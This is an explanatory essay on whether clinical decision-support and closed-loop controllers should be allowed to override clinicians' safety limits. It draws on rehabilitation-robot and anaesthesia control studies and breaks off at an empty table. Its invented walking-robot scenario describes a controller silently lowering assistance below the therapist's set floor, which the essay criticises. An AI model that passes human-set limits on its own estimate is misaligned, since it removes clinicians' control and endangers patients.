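# Should clinical decision-support systems be allowed to override clinicians' safety limits?

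## Safety limits and the ways a machine can override them

A clinical decision-support system is software that uses a patient's data to advise a clinician, prepare an order or, in some forms, act. An early one, for diagnosing abdominal pain, went into service in Leeds in 1971. Most systems only give advice. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes two usual arrangements. The clinician either forms a first opinion before seeing the software's output or sees the output from the start, and makes the decision in both cases.

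American law favours that arrangement. A 2016 Act took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition, described in the law firm Cooley's briefing *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, without relying primarily on the recommendation itself.

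A closed-loop controller measures the patient, computes an adjustment and applies it without anyone reviewing it first. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) divides such a device into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, such as an infusion pump. The algorithm compares the measured value with a target and changes the delivery to reduce the difference. FDA's examples include anaesthesia machines that change the drug rate in response to brain activity, ventilators that adjust oxygen according to the patient's blood oxygen saturation, and systems that deliver insulin according to blood glucose.

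Engineers call a human "in the loop" if they must approve each action or carry it out personally before it takes effect, and "on the loop" if they set the bounds and monitor the system while it acts by itself. In *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, Marks, van Rheede and colleagues (2025) write that the clinician on the loop sets an automatic nerve or brain stimulator's target, dose, stimulation limits and basic rules of control.

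Some physicians and investors expect AI to become a better judge than clinicians, which raises the question of whether clinicians' safety limits should still bind it. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports on a viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA* predicting that AI alone will probably outperform physicians in the cognitive parts of medicine, whether or not the physicians use AI. Its authors include medical ethicists at the University of Pennsylvania, the chief executive of Curai Health and the founder of Khosla Ventures, so the forecast comes partly from the health-technology business. The forecast covers tasks such as diagnosis and does not settle who should set the limits on treatment.

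### What a safety limit is

A safety limit is a bound that a clinician, a hospital or a manufacturer sets on what a treatment or device may do. It can be, for example, a maximum dose or a minimum level of support. The FDA's closed-loop guidance also describes caps on the total delivered over time, including what the body has not yet responded to, and on how fast delivery may change. In one of its examples, a machine that delivers anaesthetic gas should never let the oxygen fall below 21%, roughly the share in ordinary air.

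A hard limit is one that the user cannot pass. A soft limit gives a warning that the user can dismiss. Both definitions concern the person at the controls, and an automatic controller needs a rule of its own. The simplest rule is a clamp. If the algorithm computes an output *u*, the floor is *L* and the ceiling is *U*, the device delivers

min(*U*, max(*L*, *u*)),

so that a computed dose of 12 units under a ceiling of 10 comes out as 10.

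The NeuroPace RNS System, an implanted stimulator for epilepsy, has several limits controlled by different parties. According to Marks and colleagues, the device detects the electrical signs of a seizure and responds with short bursts of current, up to five "therapies" in a row for one detected event. If the signs persist after the fifth, it delivers no more until they have cleared and a new detection occurs. That cap guards against overstimulation but leaves some ongoing seizures without further treatment. A second cap, which the user can configure, limits daily stimulation episodes. The patient can also suspend treatment by holding a magnet within an inch of the implant, unless someone has disabled that function during programming.

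With any clamp, the controller may stay at its ceiling for some time while the patient is still off target. The ceiling may be too low for this patient, the sensor may be faulty, or the patient's condition may have changed in a way that calls for a different treatment. The FDA recommends that the device notify the user of this situation. The other possible response is to let the controller exceed the ceiling.

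### Four kinds of override

In a hypothetical case, a woman recovering from a stroke practises walking in a robotic leg brace. The assistance level is how strongly the robot guides or supports her movement. At 100% it carries her leg through the whole step, and at 0% she does all the work. Her therapist sets a minimum of 50% and starts the session at 60%. Ten minutes in, the controller, which compares the path of her leg with a reference path, estimates that 30% is enough.

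Suppose the controller then lowers the assistance to 30%. The machine has gone past the therapist's limit, and she wrongly believes that the robot is giving at least half of the support.

Suppose instead that the sensors register a wobble at the knee and the controller raises the assistance from 60% to 80%. This departs from the clinician's setting but not from her limit, because she set a minimum and no maximum. The machine is now more cautious than the clinician about falls, which extra support makes less likely. But the extra support also leaves the patient less to do, and weeks of that could slow the patient's recovery.

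On another day the therapist wants to see what the patient can manage, so she removes her own minimum and enters 20%. The robot's software rejects the entry because the hospital has set a hard minimum of 25% for everyone. This time the machine blocks a clinician's order, and the judgement of the people who configured it prevails over hers. If they had chosen a soft minimum, she could have dismissed a warning and continued.

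Lastly, the clinician can override the machine. For example, the controller may lower the level from 60% to 55%, which the floor permits. If the therapist then notices that the patient is holding her breath, she can raise the level to 65% or press the stop button. She also overrides the controller if it only displays its estimate of 30% and she leaves the setting unchanged.

People use "override" for several different machine actions, and evidence about one is easily misapplied to another. If prescribing software reliably stopped tenfold dosing errors, that would be a good argument for letting software block orders but no argument for letting a pump exceed the maximum dose a doctor has set, even though a machine overrules a doctor in both cases.

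The patient can also get to 30% without an override if the controller displays its estimate and the therapist agrees and lowers her floor. Anyone who wants the machine to pass the limit without asking therefore has to show that 30% is right, and also that either asking would take too long or therapists would too often wrongly refuse.

Some products act on their own but stay within limits set by clinicians. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. The physician Rajiva Gupta writes in a Hindustan Times opinion piece, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, that clinicians set the targets and limits, and that the system may withhold its advice or direct the patient to seek help. UpDoc can therefore be more cautious than the clinician's plan, but Gupta describes no way for it to be less cautious.

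### Why passing a limit needs the strongest justification

A safety limit exists for the occasions when the controller is wrong. If the controller can override the limit on the basis of its own estimate alone, the limit gives no protection on those occasions. High overall accuracy does not remove this problem. In an invented example, a controller reads the patient correctly in 990 of 1,000 sessions. In 20 of those 990, the patient would benefit from less support than the floor set by the limit. In the other 10 sessions, a sensor has slipped and the faulty estimate falls below the floor. The controller would therefore override the limit 30 times, and 10 of those overrides would be mistakes. The real proportion of mistaken overrides could be much higher or lower than one in three, and it cannot be worked out from overall accuracy alone.

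A limit can also reflect something the controller does not measure. The therapist may have chosen 50% because the patient's knee recently gave way, or because the patient is afraid of falling and will stop coming if she falls. A controller that tracks the leg's path perfectly would still lack this information. The FDA asks manufacturers to identify this kind of gap, and gives the similar example of a device that uses a single measured variable when accepted practice may rest on a comprehensive assessment of the patient.

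Marks and colleagues cite an international standard for closed-loop devices that requires the designer to make the interface convey the system's state, mode and intent in a way that fits the operator's mental model of how the system behaves. A floor that the machine may ignore fits that model badly, because clinicians expect the machine to stay above the floor they set. Once therapists learned that the machine could go down to 30% when they had set a floor of 50%, they would probably set higher floors or switch off the automatic mode.

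The other kinds of override are usually less dangerous when they go wrong. A therapist can see that the robot is giving too much support and turn it down. A doctor knows when the software has blocked an order and can look for another way to proceed, though in an emergency the delay may be serious. However, a machine that withholds insulin or oxygen as a precaution can kill the patient.

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* sets out a top tier of tasks that institutions should always leave to physicians, namely those that involve high-stakes judgement, weak verifiability, time-critical consequences or potentially irreversible harm. Exceeding a maximum drug dose can meet all four criteria. Lowering the support for a few steps, with the patient in a safety harness, meets hardly any, so the burden of proof varies with the limit. Time pressure is a doubtful criterion because it is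 also a reason to automate. The FDA says one benefit of closed-loop devices is safe treatment when time constraints make manual control unsuitable. A clinician cannot approve a burst of stimulation in the middle of a seizure, so her judgement applies at that moment only through the limits she set beforehand.

The clinician's limit may be wrong. Perhaps the therapist chose 50% out of habit, and a month at that level deprives the patient of practice she needed. The question therefore deserves evidence, which has to come from cases where the machine would override the limit and has to show how patients fare afterwards.

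### Five levels of autonomy

How much a machine may do by itself is a separate question from whether it may pass a limit. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) proposes a five-level scale for the first. The right-hand column applies the scale to the invented walking session.

| Level | Name | In the walking session |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The screen shows how closely the leg follows the reference path |
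| A1 | Advisory decision support | The screen recommends 30% |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The system prepares the change to 30%, and the therapist must confirm it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The controller adjusts the level by itself, anywhere from 50% upwards |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The system manages the patient's training over weeks and adapts its own range of action as she improves |

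The level depends on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person must authorise it in the individual case. A2 differs from A1 in that the software prepares actions to run, but a person must give explicit and informed approval before they do. The step from A2 to A3 matters more here because, from A3 onward, the machine acts without anyone approving the individual case at the time, and a person at most supervises it (a human "on the loop" rather than "in the loop").

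An older ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan, summarised in *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, has a level at which the system acts if the user approves and, just above it, a level at which the system acts unless the user vetoes the action within a set time. Liu and Liu's definition should separate these two levels, even though they might feel much alike to a busy therapist, because a therapist who was looking away when the veto period ran out has not authorised the action.

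Liu and Liu classify a pairing of task and action within a particular workflow, so one device can occupy several levels. The epilepsy stimulator would count as A3 when it delivers a burst of current, and far lower when a clinician is revising its detection settings. A higher level does not in itself permit a device to override limits, because A3 covers only delegated action within bounds. A controller that holds the 50% floor all day is at A3, but one that slips to 30% has exceeded its authority. Moving the bounds becomes a question only at A4, and even there somebody must first have granted that power. Blocking an order, by contrast, can be done by very simple software, such as a fixed minimum in a settings file.

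The scale is a proposal that its authors have not validated. They apply it to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios to show how to classify, but this does not establish that the classification is reliable or that any delegated action is safe. They leave it to independent evaluation to test whether different people would put the same system at the same level, how much work this would take, and how it would affect care. They also treat greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a given task. Other schemes classify autonomy differently. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* starts from tools with no autonomy, while *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which covers rehabilitation robots, warns against a single label and sets out separate questions about what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how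 much of the workflow runs unattended, and who sets goals, overrides the system and remains accountable.

### Three meanings of "more accurate"

The argument for letting machines override safety limits usually starts with the claim that machines are more accurate than clinicians. This claim can mean three things.

It can mean that the controller keeps a quantity closer to a set target. Engineers measure this by the tracking error, the gap between target and measurement, often averaged over time:

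mean error = (1/*T*) × Σ |target − measured value|, summed over *T* readings.

A related measure is the share of time that the patient spends within a target range. Both are surrogates for the outcome that patients care about. The target may be wrong for this patient, in which case a better controller only holds the patient closer to the wrong value. The sensor may also measure a substitute for the variable being controlled. A device that gives oxygen to newborns is meant to control the saturation of arterial blood, but it may have to work from a pulse oximeter on the skin, and FDA guidance asks manufacturers to establish how well the oximeter reading represents arterial saturation. The same guidance describes how a controller can hold a variable steady by changing the treatment more and more, so that tracking looks excellent and the bedside alarm never sounds while the patient gets worse.

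"More accurate" can also mean making the correct diagnosis more often. In a 2026 study reported by the Hindustan Times, an autonomous system called MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians. The cases came from simulated health records and could test only diagnosis, not patient outcomes.

The remaining meaning is that patients do better, which does not follow from either of the others. Gupta also mentions a 2026 Kenyan trial in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. The trial does not rule out a small benefit, but it shows that better diagnoses are not enough evidence that patients do better.

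In the walking session, the controller's 30% estimates how much help the patient needs to keep her leg near the reference path. An accurate estimate of that does not establish whether she will walk better in three months. The therapist may have set the floor for a different reason, to get her through the day without a fall. When researchers find that therapists' and controllers' settings differ, the difference alone does not show which setting is wrong.

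### Accountability and liability

If the controller drops to 30% and the patient falls, the person or company accountable for the fall may not be the one liable for it. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, answer for it and bear its consequences, while liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. A therapist may have to explain the fall to the patient's family and to her employer without owing anyone money, and a manufacturer may pay a settlement without explaining anything.

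Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the association's non-binding framework of October 2026 advises providers to assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm. By that standard, accountability differs with the kind of override. A therapist who reverses the machine has the authority and the control, and she should have some idea of the risk. When the hospital's minimum blocks her order, much of the accountability moves to whoever set the minimum. When the controller goes below her own minimum without alerting her, her name is still on the settings, but she has no control over the change, no knowledge of it and no chance to prevent the fall.

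Marks and colleagues offer a common reassurance in this field, that moving from manual to automatic adjustment does not reduce the clinical team's responsibility, only how often the team has to step in. This is reasonable for the devices they describe, because the clinician sets limits and the device keeps to them. If the device can override those limits, it is hard to see what the clinician is still responsible for. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing governance frameworks do not clearly define how to allocate accountability when AI-supported action contributes to harm, even though most current systems still work under substantial human supervision.

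## Automatic controllers compared with therapists in robotic rehabilitation

The walking session with a 50% floor is a simplified version of a real method, assist-as-needed control. A patient who gets too much help may stop trying, so engineers build controllers that add support when the patient strays from the intended movement and withdraw it when the patient does well. The amount of help used to get the leg to the right place matters because the patient's own effort is part of the treatment, whereas in closed-loop drug delivery the dose is only a means of reaching the target.

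### The LOPES II comparison

LOPES II is a treadmill with motor-driven rods that attach to the patient's pelvis and legs. *Automatic versus manual tuning of robot-assisted gait training* (2020) compared the assistance an algorithm chose on this machine with the assistance a therapist chose. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had done this. Six of the ten patients had had a stroke and four had an incomplete spinal cord injury, all more than six months earlier.

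The robot pulls each joint towards a reference path, much as a spring would. The path comes from recordings of healthy older people. The stiffness of the spring is

*K* = *K*max × (*G*/100)²,

where *G* is the assistance level in per cent and *K*max is the greatest stiffness available for that joint. Because of the square, equal steps in *G* have unequal effects. Going from 100 to 90 leaves 81% of the maximum stiffness, a loss of about a fifth. Going from 50 to 40 cuts the stiffness from 25% to 16% of the maximum, a loss of more than a third. If the robot in the invented walking session used this formula, the drop from the therapist's floor of 50% to the controller's 30% would leave a spring little more than a third as stiff as the weakest one she allowed.

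The researchers divided walking into subtasks, such as lifting the foot clear of the ground and keeping the knee stable while standing on it. There are six for each leg plus the shift of weight from side to side, which makes 13 settings. For each subtask the algorithm measures the error at a particular point in the step, for example when the knee bends furthest. Every three steps it averages the error and compares the average with two bounds:

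- above the upper bound, it raises *G* by 10 percentage points;
- below the lower bound, it lowers *G* by 10 points;
- between the two, it leaves *G* alone.

The bounds reflect how much healthy people vary when they walk in the robot with almost no assistance. For some subtasks, only one direction counts as an error. For example, bending the knee more than the reference lifts the foot higher, which is safer, so the algorithm penalises only too little bending. The designers therefore made some clinical judgements before any patient trained with the algorithm.

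The researchers asked one experienced therapist to tune the robot by hand for all ten patients, choosing the levels he would use in training. He could watch each patient walk, talk to them, consult a display of their performance on each subtask, and take as long as he liked. The patients then walked for up to three minutes on his final settings. They also walked for three minutes while the algorithm adjusted the robot, then for up to three more at the algorithm's average settings from the last 15 steps. Half of the patients started with the therapist and half with the algorithm.

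| | Algorithm | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to stable settings | 110 s | 279 s |
| Largest errors, more impaired leg | under 10° | up to 20° |
| Errors above the upper bound, more impaired leg | 10 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Patients' rating of safety (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Patients' rating of comfort | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Patients' rating of the effect on walking | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Patients' rating of the amount of assistance | 4.1 | 4.5 |

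The algorithm also achieved these results while giving patients less assistance. On the more impaired leg, the therapist gave more assistance than the algorithm in 44 of 60 cases (six subtasks for each of ten patients).

The third row of the table qualifies the second. The therapist's settings left almost the same number of subtasks outside the bounds as the algorithm's did, but his worst errors were larger, and all of them occurred in subtasks he had not tuned individually. He usually turned all the settings down together, then raised those for one to four subtasks that he thought needed it. When he individually tuned a subtask of the more impaired leg, the error exceeded the bound in only 2 of 12 cases. Much of the algorithm's advantage therefore seems to come from tuning 13 settings at once. That is a good reason to let it make the minor adjustments, but weaker evidence that the therapist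 misjudged the problems he was concentrating on.

The comparison also scored the therapist and the algorithm on deviation from the reference path, which the algorithm is designed to reduce. The therapist relied mainly on what he saw and what the patients told him, and he may have accepted deviations that let patients compensate for a weakness in their own way. The reference path was also not ideal. Nearly all the patients flexed the hip further than the reference, whether the therapist or the algorithm had tuned the robot, so assistance towards the path may have held some of them back.

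### Was the therapist too cautious?

The researchers suggest several reasons for the therapist's higher settings, including that he was being cautious to prevent stumbling and exhaustion. They point to the two most impaired patients, both with spinal cord injuries. For every subtask of the more impaired leg, the therapist set at least 50%, while the algorithm set at most 40%. Both patients could still walk with the algorithm's settings, probably because the machine was carrying much of their weight. They were also leaning on the handrails, and the therapist could not tell how much this supported them.

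The researchers thought this assistance was much higher than needed. But one of these two patients became too exhausted on the algorithm's settings and stopped after two minutes instead of three. This is only one case, and the patient might have tired anyway. Still, the therapist may have been guarding partly against exhaustion, which can't be measured from joint angles.

The therapist did not claim to have found the right settings either. He was satisfied with the result in only four of the ten patients, and he said that it was often hard to see what a change had done. The researchers propose three ways of combining his knowledge with the algorithm's speed:

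1. The algorithm recommends a level for each subtask and the therapist decides.
2. The algorithm sets every subtask, and the therapist takes over any that he wants to tune himself.
3. The therapist picks a broad band, such as "low" for 0–30%, and the algorithm chooses the exact level within it.

The first is slower than full automation but could alert the therapist to a subtask he had overlooked. The third comes closest to the clamp described earlier, since the band sets a minimum and a maximum for the algorithm. In all three, the therapist makes the final decision. Although the researchers had measured the algorithm's advantages, they did not propose letting it go outside the therapist's band.

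### How far therapists agree with each other

The LOPES II study had only one therapist, so it is impossible to tell how much his settings depended on the patients and how much on his own habits. Van Dellen, Aurich-Schuler and Labruyère (2023) examined this question in *Within- and between-therapist agreement on personalized parameters for robot-assisted gait therapy*, using the Lokomat, a widely used robotic gait trainer. The study included fourteen children and adolescents with neurological gait disorders and five therapists from one Swiss centre. For each patient, two therapists set the walking speed, the share of body weight carried by a harness and the robotic assistance, without seeing each other's choices. They aimed for a natural gait at two intensities, one that the patient could sustain for 30 minutes and one for five minutes at most. The first therapist repeated the task three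 to seven days later.

Therapists were consistent about speed and weight. In at least three-quarters of the children, the same therapist's choices on the two days differed by less than 0.2 km/h and by less than 4% of body weight. Two different therapists agreed with each other about as closely as one therapist did across the two days on speed, and slightly less closely on weight.

Therapists often disagreed, however, about how much assistance to give. Two therapists assessed 12 of the children on the same day, and at each intensity their settings differed by more than 25 percentage points for half of these children. The scale ran from 40% to 200% because it added together two of the Lokomat's controls, so 25 points is about a sixth of the range. Individual therapists were not very consistent either. At the higher intensity, the same therapist's two settings differed by more than 28 points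 for half of the children.

Van Dellen and colleagues think that assistance is harder to set than treadmill speed because its effect is harder to see. When the treadmill speeds up, the child has to hurry, and the therapist notices at once. When the assistance falls, one child may work harder and another may drift further from the path, and the Lokomat's screen shows neither the deviation nor the torque (turning force) that the robot applies. The therapists may also have had different aims. One might choose stiff guidance to let the child build strength by pushing against it, and another loose guidance to let the child explore the movement. The researchers regard both as legitimate.

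These were working settings, and nobody in the study set a safety limit. But a therapist probably uses the same judgement to choose a minimum level of assistance, so that minimum might be 50% or 75% depending on who is on duty. This is a reason to question any one therapist's minimum, and perhaps to have two therapists agree on it, but not in itself a reason to let a controller decide. Van Dellen and colleagues doubt that an algorithm with a single objective, such as a small deviation from the path, can deal with the variety of problems that impair walking.

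### A controller that copies physiotherapists

Another approach is to train the controller on therapists' decisions, a method called behavioural cloning. Molle, Tamantini and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning of Physiotherapists in Adapting Robot Control Parameter*, tried it with ten patients who had various shoulder problems and had undergone orthopaedic surgery. In each of nine rounds, patients held the end of a robot arm and reached for nine targets. The robot kept the hand inside a virtual tunnel around the intended path, with three possible levels of wall stiffness. After each round, the patient's physiotherapist, a different one for each patient, raised the level, lowered it or left it unchanged.

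The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict these choices from measurements such as force, position error, heart rate, breathing rate and skin conductance. They always tested it on a patient whose data had been left out of the training. For comparison, they used an established rule based only on mechanical power. The rule lowers the assistance if the patient's power rises by more than 10% from one round to the next, and raises it if the power falls by more than 10%.

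The network matched the physiotherapists' decisions more closely than the power rule did. Its choices had an average correlation of 0.56 with theirs, compared with −0.12 for the power rule (1 would be a perfect correlation). Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses, averaged about 15 percentage points higher, but this difference varied widely between patients and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). For one patient whose session the researchers show in detail, the network matched the physiotherapist in five of eight rounds, while the power rule did so in three.

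In the design that Molle and colleagues describe, the physiotherapist's choice replaces the module's whenever she intervenes. They have not yet tested this in practice. The physiotherapists made their choices during the sessions, and the researchers checked the network's predictions against the recordings afterwards, so no patient trained under the network's control.

Even perfect agreement with therapists would not show whether a controller makes better choices than they do. If a therapist makes the best choice in 80 rounds out of 100, a perfect copy of her is right in the same 80. A better controller that is right in 90 rounds must differ from her in at least ten, so it can agree with her in at most 90. The copy would therefore score higher on a test of agreement than the better controller. Somebody has to follow the patients to find out which choices were best, because the therapist's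 own choices cannot be the standard.

Another limitation of the study is that each patient had only one physiotherapist, so the data cannot separate what a patient needed from what that physiotherapist tended to do. Two physiotherapists might have made different choices for the same shoulder, as the Swiss therapists did for the same child. Molle and colleagues did not set out to measure this. They see the module as a possible aid for less experienced therapists, which seems sensible because it copies experienced ones, but beginners who rely on it may be slower to develop their own judgement.

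### An arm exoskeleton that takes account of the task

Some controllers respond to more than the distance from a path. Falkowski (2026), in *Intelligent Robot-Aided, Task-Oriented Physiotherapy Method for Upper Limb Rehabilitation*, tested the SmartEx-Home exoskeleton, a motorised arm brace, on 34 adults with various heart, nerve and orthopaedic conditions. They practised six everyday actions, such as pouring a drink and closing curtains, five times each in three ways. In the first, the robot yielded to the patient's push by a constant amount and corrected deviations from the path. In the second, an algorithm compared the action with stored everyday tasks and checked for functional errors and compensation, where one part of the body makes up for another. It helped mainly to prevent these. In the third, a physiotherapist guided the arm without the robot.

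Sensors on the skin recorded the electrical activity of eight muscles during six actions. Muscle activity was similar in the two robot modes. Across the 48 comparisons, one for each muscle in each action, it was significantly higher in the context-aware mode in five and lower in one. Averaged over all the data, it was about 6% higher in the context-aware mode.

Muscle work was about three times as high with the context-aware robot as with the physiotherapist. But the measure adds up muscle activity over time, and the physiotherapist's exercises were much quicker. The muscles were active for about three times as long with the robot, and this alone could account for most of the gap. Falkowski acknowledges the difference in duration and adds that patients may have tensed their muscles to cope with the exoskeleton's mechanical constraints. The result therefore does not establish that the robot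 gave better exercise, let alone that patients recovered more.

Falkowski also argues that the robot should be more cautious than a physiotherapist. Physiotherapists often work close to the patient's pain limit to extend the range of movement quickly, but a robot may react too slowly to a pain reflex and damage soft tissue. A physiotherapist holding the arm can stop when she feels it stiffen, so it is reasonable to let her go further than a device she only supervises. Falkowski accepts that progress with a more cautious robot might be slower but suggests that more practice could make up for it. In the LOPES II study, by contrast, the therapist was usually more cautious than the automatic controller.

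### Cut-offs, slowing and deflection

Rehabilitation robots also have protections that apply regardless of how much help the patient needs. The arm robot that Molle and colleagues used interrupts the session if the force between patient and robot exceeds 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. The Lokomat stops if the torque or the deviation from the path becomes too large.

The protection these cut-offs give depends on the assistance level. In a spring-like controller, the torque is the stiffness multiplied by the deviation, so if the controller halves the stiffness, the leg can deviate twice as far before reaching the torque limit. Lowering the assistance therefore weakens the torque limit's protection against large deviations, even though the limit itself has not changed. A separate limit on deviation, like the Lokomat's, maintains that protection.

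*Robotic Trail Maker Platform for Rehabilitation in Neurological Conditions* (Annamraju, Nisar and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which patients connect dots on a screen using a small desktop robot that can push with only 3.3 newtons. The robot pulls the patient's hand back towards the line in proportion to the error, and the therapist adjusts the strength of that pull with a slider during the session, for example when the patient reaches a sharp corner. A second force keeps the hand in the plane of the drawing, and the engineers designed it to stay on regardless of the level of assistance the therapist chooses.

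A sudden stop at a boundary can cause a jolt, so some engineers prefer to act earlier. In *A Shared Control Approach to Safely Limiting Patient Motion*, Belli, Hu and colleagues (2025) worked on injuries of the rotator cuff, the muscles and tendons that hold the upper arm in its socket. They used a computer model of the shoulder to estimate how much each position strains the tendons, and marked positions above a chosen strain as unsafe. They tried two ways of keeping the patient out of those positions.

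The first method slows the arm only when it is close to the unsafe zone and heading towards it. The robot adds a drag that grows with the arm's speed. With the settings in the experiment, an arm moving at 20 centimetres a second would meet a drag of about 7 newtons. If the arm enters the zone anyway, the robot pulls it to the nearest safe point. The second method predicts the arm's movement over the next second. If the predicted path crosses the zone, the robot plans a small detour, plays a sound, steers the arm around the zone and then hands back control.

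In a test with one healthy person and a single artificial unsafe zone, the peak force was about 8 newtons with the drag, about 6 with the detour, and over 17 with a plain boundary and no warning. The participant still entered the unsafe zone while the drag was on. The engineers also had to simplify the physics to plan detours fast enough. Calculating with the arm's full dynamics took 740 milliseconds on average, most of the one-second forecast, while treating the arm as a single moving point took 12 milliseconds. In simulation, the two versions ended about two degrees apart.

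A physiotherapist who tried an early version found the corrections too aggressive, and Belli and colleagues softened them before the experiment. An earlier system from the same group had boundaries meant to keep both therapists and patients out of the unsafe zones. Such a boundary resembles the hospital's hard minimum in the invented walking session, so evidence for it would not be evidence for a controller that reduces support below the therapist's minimum.

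Small studies provide little evidence about injuries. One child in the Lokomat study missed the second visit because of foot wounds, but van Dellen and colleagues do not give the cause. If a way of setting the robot injured one patient in a hundred, a study of ten patients would still have about a 90% chance of recording no injuries. The absence of serious harm in experiments of this size therefore cannot justify removing a limit meant to prevent rare accidents.

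### The case for giving therapists more control

Hasson, Manczurowsky and colleagues (2023), in *Neurorehabilitation robotics*, argue that engineers have been taking therapists too far out of the process. They write that after more than 30 years of research, robots have not convincingly restored more function than conventional therapy. They cite a 2020 clinical guideline that recommends against current robotic treadmill training after stroke, spinal cord injury and brain injury. However, the LOPES II researchers cite reviews in which robot-assisted training made independent walking after stroke more likely. Hasson and colleagues accept that robots have one clear benefit, which is sparing therapists from guiding a patient's leg by hand through hundreds of steps, work that is exhausting and can injure them.

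Control of a rehabilitation robot can be divided into levels by how quickly the therapist can act. At the highest level, she chooses a programme and can pause or stop it. At the middle level, she can intervene in each movement, for instance by deciding when the robot starts a step. At the lowest level, she controls the force from moment to moment. In one such system, the therapist holds a small handle that follows the patient's leg movement on a smaller scale. When she pushes the handle, a robot arm pushes the leg with a proportionally larger force, and she can feel how the leg responds.

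One of their arguments is that a therapist who only supervises a robot has to judge the movement by eye and loses the information her hands would give her. This fits the two gait studies rather well, since the LOPES II therapist often could not see what his adjustments had done, and the Lokomat therapists agreed least about the setting with the least visible effect. Better displays might solve part of the problem without a return to hands-on therapy.

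Hasson and colleagues also propose that human inconsistency may be useful. If a robot lifts the leg in the same way at every step, the patient may come to rely on the lift and step lower when it is gone. A therapist never applies quite the same force twice, and that variability may prevent the patient from adapting to the help. They concede that too much unpredictability could do harm. But a robot can vary its force too, and van Dellen and colleagues list added noise among the existing training methods, so any benefit from variability does not have to come from a person.

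Hasson and colleagues make their strongest point about unusual situations. A patient's pain, fatigue and mood can change within minutes, and a therapist can respond by helping, resisting or doing nothing. They judge that current adaptive controllers cannot do this. But continuous control is demanding, and a brief lapse of attention could turn a helpful push into one that works against the patient. They therefore also consider systems in which the therapist demonstrates the help, the robot repeats it, and the algorithm returns control to her when it detects a situation it cannot handle. That last step depends on the algorithm recognising its own failures, and safety limits are there because it may be unable to.

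### Recovery

Assist-as-needed control is based on the idea that patients recover more when they get less help, which has some support. The LOPES II researchers cite a four-week study by Park and colleagues of recent stroke patients. Those whose assistance fell gradually from 100% to 60% improved more in walking and balance than those who stayed at 100%. However, the study compared reduced assistance with full assistance, and a therapist can reduce assistance too, not just an algorithm. The researchers also cite two studies that found improvement after training with automatic controllers, but neither had a control group, so it is unclear whether the controllers caused the improvement.

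*Automatic versus manual tuning of robot-assisted gait training* notes that lower assistance may also tire patients and shorten their sessions, and that nobody yet knew whether short, hard sessions work better than long, easier ones. The exact level of assistance may also matter less than the dispute over it suggests. Van Dellen and colleagues mention a study in which walking speed and weight support were more important for predicting patients' outcomes than robotic assistance was. They suspect that therapists' inconsistent settings may partly explain this.

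None of the controller studies described here measured recovery. The LOPES II researchers called for clinical trials in 2020, and in 2026 both Falkowski and Molle and colleagues left patient outcomes to future work. A trial that compared automatic with therapist-set assistance over several weeks, and then tested patients outside the robot, would show whether the algorithm's smaller errors benefit patients. Deciding whether the algorithm should be free to pass a limit would require a different trial, one that randomly assigned patients to a controller that respects the therapist's floor or to the same controller without one, and that counted falls and early stops as well as gains in walking.

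Until someone runs such a trial, the controller can display its lower estimate and let the therapist decide whether to change her floor. This would have added little time in the LOPES II study, because the algorithm reached stable settings in under two minutes on average and the therapist was in the room. Falkowski hopes eventually to bring robotic therapy closer to home use, with little supervision, so the therapist might not be available to ask. But a patient at home needs the floor more, because the therapist would not be there to catch a fall.

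## Randomized trials of automatic control of drugs, breathing support and nerve stimulation

Closed-loop controllers for drugs, oxygen and ventilators have been tested in much larger trials than rehabilitation robots. Two of these trials appeared in March 2026, each with results from more than 1,000 patients. Unlike the robot studies, they counted deaths and complications.

### How feedback control works

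Suppose an anaesthetist uses a closed-loop controller to keep a patient asleep with propofol, a drug that a pump infuses into a vein. The controller repeats four steps:

1. The sensor takes a reading. Electrodes on the forehead pick up the brain's electrical activity, and a monitor converts it into the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 that falls as anaesthesia deepens.
2. The controller calculates the error. With a target of 50, a reading of 60 gives an error of 10.
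3. It computes a new infusion rate from the error.
4. The actuator, here the pump, delivers the drug at that rate. The patient responds after a delay, and later readings show the response.

The textbook formula for the third step is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule:

*u* = *K*p × *e* + *K*i × ∫*e* d*t* + *K*d × d*e*/d*t*

Here *u* is the computed rate, *e* is the error, and the three *K*s are constants that the designers tune. The first term responds to the present error. The second adds up past errors, so a small persistent error gradually raises the rate until the error is gone. The third responds to how fast the error is changing, so the controller can act early when the patient starts to wake and ease off as the reading returns to target.

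Many medical controllers use other rules. *Robotic Anesthesia*, a 2011 review, describes a propofol controller that also allows for the time the monitor takes to average its data and the drug takes to reach its peak effect. The epilepsy stimulator described earlier only switches on and off.

The clamp described earlier acts between the third and fourth steps, before the computed rate reaches the pump. In the made-up example below, the anaesthetist sets a ceiling of 10 milligrams of propofol per kilogram per hour. The constants are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, past errors already add up to 120, and the surgeon makes the first cut just after minute 0.

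| Minute | BIS | Error | Sum of errors | Computed rate | Delivered rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
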